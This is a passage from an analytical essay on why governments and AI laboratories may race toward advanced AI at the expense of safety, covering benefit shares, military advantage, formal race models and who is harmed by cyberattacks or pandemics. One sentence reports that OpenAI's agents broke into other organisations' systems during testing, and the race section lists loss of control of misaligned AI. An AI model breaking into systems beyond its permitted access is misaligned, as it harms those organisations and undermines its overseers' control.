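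The 19-day withdrawal showed other countries that their access depended on decisions in Washington, but it did not make the United States richer. A longer cut-off could raise the host's share of the gains while lowering its actual gains. Suppose the host receives 45 of 100 units, and a cut-off reduces foreign users' gains by 30 units and those of the host's own companies by 5. The host then has 40 of the remaining 65 units, so its share rises from 45% to 62% even though it receives less. A government would rarely do this to maximize income, but it might do so to stay ahead of other countries.

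### Countries without frontier AI

In an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, recorded on June 19, 2026, Leicht argued that by default, countries that build no frontier models "capture all the risk" as AI spreads through their societies and get very little of the benefit. The argument rests on lead times. A country that has the best AI a few months early finds a new material first, builds a better product with it, and uses what it learns in the next round of research. Its rivals get the same AI later, so their products are always a few months behind. The leading country may also patent its discoveries before anyone else can make them.

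Leicht admitted that a lead of a few months might not matter much yet. If a new product takes 24 months to go from laboratory to market, a European company that learns of the idea slightly later loses little. The lead becomes valuable when automated factories can turn a design into a product within weeks. The argument therefore applies mainly to a later stage, when AI speeds up production as well as research.

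Leicht thinks building a rival frontier model would be the surest protection. It would cost a group of allied countries about $500 billion over four years, less than Anthropic alone had committed to spend over a decade. The group could afford that, but it would also need around 3 million advanced chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, and the United States could withhold both. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. The fallback is to make things that abundant intelligence can't quickly replace. An AI-designed cure still needs clinical trials and a factory, and countries such as South Korea and Japan are good at that kind of work.

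AI could even leave some countries worse off. Leicht warned that if a government protects jobs by making it hard to dismiss workers, its companies might lose their customers to foreign competitors that use AI better. In his example, unemployment stays at 5% for another year or two and then reaches 15%. If losses like these outweighed the benefits abroad, the host would gain more than the world as a whole, and its benefit share would exceed 100%. But Leicht's remedy is a more flexible labour market, which the importing country can create itself, and this suggests that it also controls much of the outcome.

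The best argument against Leicht's view is that models once at the frontier soon become cheap. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Once a model is released, its developer can't withdraw it or raise its price. Its availability also limits what other developers can charge. If a free model translates contracts well enough, customers have little reason to pay a high price for a better one. They therefore benefit from open-weight models even if they never use one. CNAS is uncertain how much of the market such "good enough" AI will capture.

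Abecassis and colleagues doubt that open models will remain an adequate substitute. Some licences restrict use, as Meta's does for most military applications. More importantly, once open models become capable enough to worry national security agencies, those agencies will probably press developers not to publish them. Keeping up with the leaders also costs money every year, while the leaders can fund their next models from their profits.

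The disagreement depends on how much of AI's value comes from the newest capabilities. A nine-month-old model may do nearly everything needed in accounting or customer service, but in cyber defence it may be useless against an attacker with a current one. Leicht's fears are most plausible where being second is worth little, as in patent races, and least plausible in ordinary services, which make up most of a modern economy. For now, heavy foreign use of American models and competition among developers suggest that other countries benefit substantially.

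### A range for the benefit share

Nobody has measured the benefit share directly. The ranges in the table are inferences from assumed inputs. They cover only economic gains to the United States, and exclude military advantage and any deliberate scheme to share benefits. The host keeps less than 100% of the sellers' gain because foreign shareholders and chip suppliers get some of it. It keeps at least 25% of the users' gain, which is roughly the American share of world output.

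| Case | Sellers' share of the gain (s) | Host's part of the sellers' share (p) | Host's part of the users' share (u) | Benefit share (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, low | 5% | 70% | 30% | 32% |
| Today, high | 30% | 85% | 50% | 61% |
| More advanced AI, cheap and widely available | 5% | 70% | 25% | 27% |
| More advanced AI, few sellers and restricted access | 60% | 85% | 70% | 79% |

A reasonable range for the host country's share is therefore about 30–60% today and 25–80% under more advanced AI. The second range is wider because the same technical progress could lead to fierce competition or to a lasting monopoly. The United States may keep most of the economic gain today, but the evidence doesn't establish that it does.

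The case for a gap between national and global interests doesn't depend on that claim. In the earlier model, with a harm share of one tenth, a host with 27% of the gains would choose a speed of about 0.73, and one with 79% would choose about 0.89. A host would prefer the world's best speed, 0.5, only if its benefit share fell to one tenth, far below the lowest case in the table.

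## Military advantage as a good that only counts relative to rivals

The United States can gain a military advantage over China only if China falls behind. Economic gains can be shared, as when an American model makes German factories more productive and both countries benefit. The estimate that the host country keeps about 30–60% of the economic gains leaves out military advantage. Including it gives the host more reason to develop AI quickly.

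### Positional goods

A positional good is something whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others. The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never gave a short definition. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as old master paintings or land beside the sea. Most economists instead use Robert Frank's definition, in which a good's value depends on how it compares with what others have.

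Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, illustrates positional goods with two choices. Most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. Housing is therefore more positional than holidays. Military superiority is positional both because only one country can be the strongest and because an army's strength depends on whom it might have to fight.

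When one owner gains more of a positional good, others are worse off. If one country's army gets stronger, for example, its rival's army protects less well, even though that army hasn't changed. Other goods don't have this effect. A loaf of bread feeds its owner equally well however much bread the neighbours have, and a public good, such as a low chance of an AI disaster, benefits the neighbours too.

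Frank compares the result to an arms race. Suppose two rival countries each move 10 units of spending from consumption to weapons. Neither becomes stronger relative to the other, and each has 10 units less to consume. A British army memo of 1903 described the same problem for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If either Britain or Russia built one alone, it would gain an advantage, but if both did, the advantages would cancel out and each would still have paid for a railway.

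Frank adds that the race happens only because weapons are more positional than consumption. If people minded being poorer than their rivals as much as being less well armed, the two concerns would balance and there would be no race. In AI, safety is the counterpart of consumption. Americans benefit from a lower chance of catastrophe whether or not China is safer still, so by Frank's reasoning, rival governments will put too much into speed and too little into safety.

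### Adding a strategic prize to the speed model

Suppose that leading in AI also brings the host a strategic prize, S, which it takes from a rival and which grows with speed in the same way as the other gains. The host's net gain becomes

(bG + S)(2x − x²) − dHx²,

and its preferred speed becomes

x = (bG + S)/(bG + S + dH).

With the earlier numbers and a prize of 100, this is 150/160, or about 0.94, up from 0.83. The global optimum stays at 0.5, because the rival loses exactly what the host wins.

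| Strategic prize | Host's preferred speed | World's net gain at that speed | Host's loss if it slows to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 27.8 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 11.7 | 30.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.9 | 255.1 |

A larger prize can't raise the host's speed much, because the host was already going fast. The prize has a much greater effect on what the host gives up by slowing down. It takes more than four times as much to persuade a government to accept the global optimum with a prize of 100 as with none.

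The host also wins the prize only if its rival fails to keep up. If the rival speeds up equally, the host gets no prize, and its net gain is 41.0 at 0.94, slightly less than the 41.7 it would have had at 0.83. These figures leave out any danger from the rival's faster development, which formal race models include.

When rival countries both advance, their military gains might not cancel out exactly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. If ψ is 1, equal progress leaves both countries as secure as before. If ψ is lower, both become more secure, and if it is higher, both become less secure.

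Other countries may also care who wins. If an American lead benefited the United States and its friends by 20 more than it harmed China and everyone else, the global optimum would rise to about 0.55. If the losers lost 20 more than the winners gained, the optimum would fall to about 0.44. Someone who thinks the world would be much better off with the United States ahead can therefore favour more speed on moral grounds, but would have to believe the net benefit is very large to justify 0.94.

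### When states care about relative gains

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states turn down deals that would benefit them because a partner would benefit more. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states mainly fear cheating, since no world government enforces agreements, and that international institutions can reduce this fear. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood the realist view of anarchy. Realists hold that states also worry about a partner gaining more than they do, because the partner could later use that advantage against them.

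Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to trace states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face, not to a preference for being ahead. According to an essay on the international relations website E-IR, this concern depends on how much states would lose in a war. If they would lose little, a partner's larger gain is dangerous and cooperation is difficult. States can judge a deal mostly by what it brings them when the losses would be too great for war to be a real option.

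Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more competitors. Suppose a deal gives country A 2 units and country B 3. If they are the only two countries, A falls behind by 1. If there are ten countries and A compares itself with the average of the other nine, A gains 2 while that average rises by only a third of a unit, so refusing the deal would leave A worse off in relative as well as absolute terms.

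Snidal's result remains disputed. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof. Mosher argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003) that the result depends on two inaccurate assumptions.

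Even if Snidal is right that relative gains matter less when more countries are involved, frontier AI is close to the two-country case, where they matter most. The United States may worry little about Germany benefiting more from a shared safety standard, but a great deal about China benefiting more. But both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so war between them would be ruinous, and a somewhat larger gain for one shouldn't frighten the other very much unless AI let one side disarm the other.

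### Protective and threatening uses of AI

The value of military AI depends less on what rivals have when it protects one country without threatening another. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) analyses how the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. This dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

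Some uses of AI look good by this test. A warning system that better recognizes false alarms makes accidental war less likely, and each side benefits if the other has one too. Repairing flaws in the software that runs a power grid protects that grid without endangering anyone else's.

Technology built for defense can still threaten a rival. A missile shield protects cities, but it could also block a rival's retaliation after a nuclear attack, and the threat of that retaliation is what deters the attack. China could use undersea sensors to guard its own submarines or to hunt American ones. An AI model that finds software flaws so that they can be repaired can also find them for an attacker.

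It is also hard to know how strong a rival's AI is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore both believe they were ahead, or one could enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

Many scholars reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, although they accept that military applications could produce an arms race. The defence analyst Paul Scharre also argues that military spending on AI falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks a real arms race, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). *Mutually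 Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes his view that the competition is "much more accurately described as a security dilemma".

If so, most of AI's value isn't positional, and a strategic prize of 20 may be more realistic than one of 100. The main reason to expect a much larger prize is that the leader in AI could dominate everyone else.

### The dispute over decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor take control over all others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out, then criticize, the case for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to provide one. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. According to the argument they criticize, AGI could automate most or all labour, and the country that controlled it would make economic and technological progress much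 faster than its rivals and turn that progress into military superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

The argument depends on a small lead growing into a large one. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the first country to automate AI research could pull further ahead through recursive self-improvement, then interfere with its rivals' AI projects and develop new kinds of weapons. The British think tank Chatham House similarly describes the goal of US–China competition as an advantage that rivals could not match. A government that believes this has reason to hurry, both because it hopes to gain this advantage and because it fears what would happen if a rival gained it first.

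Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would grow large enough to bring military dominance. A very advanced system might defeat an opponent using today's AI, but not one that is only slightly behind. Delaney agrees that the size of the gap matters, and that reaching some threshold a week early would not bring supremacy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite historical work suggesting that countries rarely turn general-purpose technologies into military dominance quickly. Winning a war may still depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories take time to build.

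Followers can also catch up by copying or stealing models. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rated AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where the top level means a company can resist the most serious operations of powerful states. But a stolen model is less useful to a country with fewer chips to run it on, so theft would probably shrink an American lead without eliminating it. A rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

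Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead can achieve. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this argument in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate terms to Russia on matters over which Russia would risk nuclear war. To remove that limit, a country would have to make retaliation impossible by destroying every enemy nuclear weapon in a first strike, disabling the enemy's command networks, or building a nearly perfect missile defence.

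Submarines are the hardest targets in a first strike. They move through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the other side could jam the sensors or deploy decoys that play recordings of submarines. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines during parts of the Cold War, but an attacker would have to do far better and find every submarine at once, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

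Lalwani and Winter-Levy acknowledge that very rapid AI progress could change this, because rivals might have no time to develop countermeasures. Deterrence also does little to protect countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, so a leader in AI could gain considerable power over them even if it could not dominate China or Russia.

A decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival looks unlikely unless AI progress is both very fast and hard to copy. But a government could pursue one without thinking it likely. In the speed model, a 5% chance of a prize of 1,000 counts as much as a certain prize of 50, and raises the host's preferred speed from 0.83 to 0.91. The rival's beliefs matter too. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say that even an unfounded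 fear of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing to AGI isn't in a country's own interest, even if it expects to win. They start from the case for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to both racing. They then revise the payoffs in two steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

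| Outcome for one country | Payoff according to supporters of racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision reflects dangers that the winner would share. These include loss of control of misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war, a gradual transfer of power to machines, and a build-up of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would address only the loss of control. A race also cuts into safety research, because researchers have half as long with each generation of models if development goes twice as fast.

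The second revision lowers the value of racing alone, because AGI may not bring a decisive advantage. Racing and restraint are now both worth 3 if the other country holds back, but racing is still worth 1 and restraint 0 if the other country races. A government that took its rival's choice as given would therefore have no reason to hold back.

The case for restraint depends on how a country can influence its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, while deterrence and cooperation make it less likely, and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

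They also denied in 2025 that a race between countries had begun, citing modest government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the release of open-weight models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign in China's public behaviour that it was racing to superintelligence, and noted that the United States had loosened some controls on chip exports to China. This evidence concerns governments' intentions, but companies in both countries were competing hard by then. A government that sees a rival's companies advancing quickly may struggle to tell commercial competition from a national race.

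## How models of an AI race explain too little safety

The payoff tables that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revised let each country either race or hold back. A competitor that races must also decide how much safety to give up. Several formal models describe that decision, and some of the best known build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

### Safety as a lead divided by enmity

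In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

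A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much less the team values a rival's success than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it can then expect almost s − Δ. Cutting is worthwhile if

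s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and e = 0.5, its safety is 0.6. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could expect 0.4 from losing but almost 0.5 from taking fewer precautions and winning, so it would take fewer. The leader has to consider how much the follower minds losing, even if the leader bears no grudge.

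Enmity, e, represents the positional motive, so it includes only what a country gains by beating its rival or fears losing if its rival wins. If AI-designed medicines would reach both countries whoever built the AI, their value is part of 1 − e. A government that expects the winner to dominate everyone else has an e close to 1, while one that thinks second place would be tolerable has a low e.

Sharing the prize therefore makes a race safer, as Bova, Müller and Harack showed in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). If the winner had to give half of its prize to causes that every competitor valued as highly as its own profits, an enmity of 1 would fall to 0.5, and the leader's safety in the example would rise from 0.3 to 0.6.

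Having more teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. In this model, every team loses everything in a disaster and nobody is outside the race. Rivals can therefore run a large risk of ruin even when they bear all the harm themselves.

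### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that better information can increase the danger. In their model of two teams with e = 1 and capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, there is no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own, because both take every precaution. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

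When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety, so the winner has cut corners only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners if they are nearly equal in capability, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the competitors states and added luck. The state with the better net performance (capability minus safety) no longer wins for certain. If its advantage is g, its chance of winning is

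1/(1 + exp(−mg)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and an 88% chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result is again Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because a small cut in safety then does more to improve a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public information makes a race safer. With public information, a state that is far behind can see that it can't win by cutting safety, but two nearly equal states can see that a small cut could settle the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

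They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb. The American government spent heavily and later went ahead with the Trinity test, although Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere.

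Their examples of how information affects a race come from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials couldn't check this, thought they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. With the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead and demonstrated its progress publicly, which set off the space race.

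These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it well, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the four combinations of public or private information and a large or small gap. Also, the main danger in the missile race came from the number of missiles rather than from shortcuts that made each missile less safe.

For AI, much depends on whether the remaining steps are now clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid progress could make states take more risk, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Lifland and colleagues now give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. If governments share that view, they probably see the race as more decisive than they did in 2023, and learning that a rival is close could make them less careful.

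Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster too. Each state then invests less in safety, because part of the benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins. Frontier AI seems closer to this version. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing, and the agents of a developer that is behind in the race could do the same.

### A prize and a shared hazard

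In Gan's model, three laboratories choose how fast to advance instead of choosing an abstract level of safety. During the takeoff, the period of very rapid progress, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level by almost two thirds. But each laboratory counts only part of the danger its speed creates, and it also wants to win a prize.

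The prize is commercial leadership, which Gan sets at half of the industry's total value. A laboratory that finishes early is more likely to win it. A one-year head start over two rivals that are level with each other raises its chance from a third to 55%. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

Gan compares the laboratories' decisions by how much danger one more month of delay must remove before they accept it. V is the reduction in cumulative hazard (roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe) when all N laboratories take a month longer. If they decide together, they lose only the discount rate, r, by delaying, because one of them will get the prize anyway. They therefore delay until V falls to r.

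A laboratory that decides alone counts only V/N, its own part of the benefit that its delay brings to everyone. It also gives up some of its chance of winning. If π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, the laboratory stops slowing down when

V/N = r + κπ(N − 1)/N, which means V = Nr + κπ(N − 1).

Gan's example has three laboratories, with r = 0.25% a month, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075. Laboratories that decide together accept a month's delay if it removes at least 0.25% of hazard. Racing laboratories require about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that 8.3%.

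| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but count all the danger from their own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
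| A common rule has no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for finishing dates, and the other figures are Gan's own. The earlier figure of 4.1% for a common rule applies if every laboratory also uses a quarter of its compute for safety.

The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the laboratories begin to count all the danger from their own research. Removing it before closes 91% of the gap, and removing it after closes 39%. The 65% given earlier is the average of the two. When the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the shares are 69% and 20%.

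The two causes reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger is more willing to take risks for the prize. In the baseline, removing either cause alone closes more than half of the gap.

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half of their compute on research. The calculation shows how much laboratories would have to gain from a head start for such a fast race to make sense to them. It doesn't show that real laboratories care this much about winning.

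The common rule maximizes the laboratories' combined value, which leaves out their customers' benefits and everyone else's losses, so it isn't necessarily best for the world either. It still nearly halts capability research, which means that three selfish laboratories would choose a very slow pace if they could bind one another to it.

### One laboratory's restraint and the White House accord

If only one laboratory adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three. The restrained laboratory would also do better by speeding up again, so Gan expects voluntary pledges on speed to fail.

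The White House accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model either, because a company would still gain just as much from finishing early. The accord's audits could reduce the risk by making companies do more safety work, but they would partly offset this by racing faster. If audits made safety research more productive, for example, faster racing would cancel 26–34% of the benefit.

The model may exaggerate this reaction. When Gan requires every laboratory to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, racing laboratories put the other three quarters into research and leave none for customers. Real companies need revenue from customers to pay for their chips, but in the model that revenue has no value during the takeoff. Gan also doesn't model how well auditors would do their work or whether they might stop a dangerous project.

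With two competing laboratories instead of three, the probability of catastrophe is 53%, and with four it is 81%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed.

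Complete openness would have the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share in all the danger its research created, so the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual releases, however, come late and leave out a lot, and foreign competitors can read them too.

### Assumed inputs and uncertain finish lines

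Gan took the illustrative 18 months, 75% risk and three companies from Lifland and colleagues. That risk is far higher than the 5 to 10% the median AI researcher gave in surveys Gan cites, although those surveys weren't about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general.

Gan's method fails for some plausible inputs. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest makes laboratories choose to spend exactly half of their compute on research, because the risk is so low that they would spend more than half even without a prize. The model also can't reproduce that choice when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. This is a serious limitation because the median takeoff forecasts that Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months.

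Short takeoffs don't fit the model because speed can improve safety as well as reduce it. When dangerous capabilities arrive within a few months, finishing sooner shortens the exposure to them. This failure to fit doesn't mean that racing would stop. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength instead of refitting it, laboratories facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months use 95% of their compute for research, and the risk is 77–79%.

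The laboratories in Gan's model also choose one level of research and keep to it throughout, so they can't watch a rival and respond. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, and this ability sometimes sustains restraint.

Finishing first may also bring less reward than these models suggest. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that later entrants can use the leader's research and learn from its experience of the market. They add that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Competitors would still have reason to hurry, especially when close together, but losing one round would hurt them less.

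These models explain why competitors who all fear a disaster may still take too little care, and which changes would make them more careful. Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the strength of the contest for frontier AI, so the models can't show how large the actual risk is.

### When the racers are states

The laboratories in Gan's model compete for customers, whereas governments may want military superiority or fear that a rival will gain it. In a companion model of two countries, Gan makes strategic control worth four times as much as everything else a country gets from survival, and says that no evidence guides either value. Someone who doubts that AI will bring a decisive advantage would have reason to give strategic control a much lower value.

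A disaster may also harm some states more than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that it harms all states equally, and remark that igniting the atmosphere would certainly do so. A smaller catastrophe could leave one country largely intact. Suppose the follower would still have a fraction k of the value of winning after a disaster. The comparison that gave Δ/e then gives

s = Δ(1 − k)/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.36 if the follower expects to keep 40%. So when one country believes it would survive a disaster, its rival becomes less careful too. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar result by assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

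Even a disaster that harmed everyone equally might not restrain rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that such a disaster cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy.

A larger lead doesn't always make a race between states safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula it does, because the follower has more ground to make up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A large American lead might therefore provoke China rather than reassure it if China could not accept second place.

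A government can impose a common rule on its own laboratories, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up. In Gan's model of laboratories, a rule that delays development by at most 12 months reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, about two fifths of the improvement possible without that limit. The United States could perhaps achieve this reduction alone, although the calculation leaves out any danger from Chinese development. Lifland and colleagues suggest that international agreements could gain years or even decades.

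Each country also contains several competing companies, so a full model would need races within countries as well as between them. It would also need to include people outside the race, because even if the American and Chinese governments agreed on the pace that was best for the two of them, they would ignore harm to everyone else. In the earlier model of one government's choice, if the two countries together received 70% of the gains and suffered 30% of the harm, they would choose a speed of 0.70, while the best speed for the world would be 0.50.

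## Who is harmed by AI catastrophes short of extinction

In most of the examples so far, the host country suffers a tenth of the world's harm. Its real harm share depends on the kind of disaster and on whether one counts lives or money. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output. Its harm share would therefore be about 4% in a disaster that killed people at the same rate everywhere, and about 25% in one that destroyed the same fraction of every country's income. For China, both figures are about 17%. Real harm shares will usually differ from these figures because few disasters spread their damage so evenly.

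### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

A large cyberattack does the most damage where people rely most on connected computers, and the damage lasts longest where spare equipment and skilled engineers are scarce. Rich countries are therefore more exposed, but they also recover faster.

The best-known attack to spread far beyond its target is NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in June 2017. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) recounts that it hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies and more than 22 banks, and that by one government estimate it wiped a tenth of the computers in Ukraine. It also spread through the internal networks of multinational companies, and even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Part of the code came from a hacking tool that the US National Security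 Agency had built and failed to keep secret.

Greenberg lists losses for six large companies, totaling about $2.3 billion. Three American companies (Merck, FedEx and Mondelez) suffered 64% of that. The true American share was probably lower, because FedEx's loss was at a European subsidiary and the list leaves out victims like Ukrainian hospitals, which don't report losses to shareholders, but it was surely far above 4%. The Danish shipping company Maersk could restart its network only because one copy of some essential data survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline.

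NotPetya is a poor guide to an attack that kills people. It destroyed data and didn't return once companies had rebuilt their computers, whereas AI agents could keep looking for new ways in. If an attack cut off electricity and water for weeks, people would suffer most where hospitals have no generators and families have no savings, so the American share of the harm would fall.

### An engineered pandemic

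If someone used AI to design a dangerous pathogen, the number of deaths in each country would depend on its health care, its access to vaccines, the age of its population and how many people could afford to stay at home. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have been expected without the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Countries by income | Share of excess deaths | Approximate share of world population |
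|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 16% |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 32% |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 43% |
| Low | 4% | 9% |

The United States had about 930,000 of these deaths, or 6% of the total, so Americans died at a higher rate than the world average despite their country's wealth. The poorest countries seem to have had low death rates, although many of them register few deaths and their estimates rely on modelling. The rates were low mainly because their populations are young and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. At any given age, however, poverty made the disease more dangerous. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey et al., 2022) found that infected people in developing countries were about twice as likely to die as people of the same age in rich countries.

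An engineered pathogen might kill young people too. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed many young adults, and death rates differed more than thirtyfold between countries. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) applied those rates to the 2004 population and estimated that a similar pandemic would have killed 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries and perhaps 1% in the United States.

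Both pandemics came from nature, and rich countries fared better in 2021 largely because they got vaccines first. By the end of that year they had fully vaccinated about seven in ten of their people, while low-income countries had vaccinated fewer than one in ten. Against a pathogen designed to evade vaccines, rich countries could lose that advantage for a long time, and the American share would move back towards 4% or above it.

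### War through escalation

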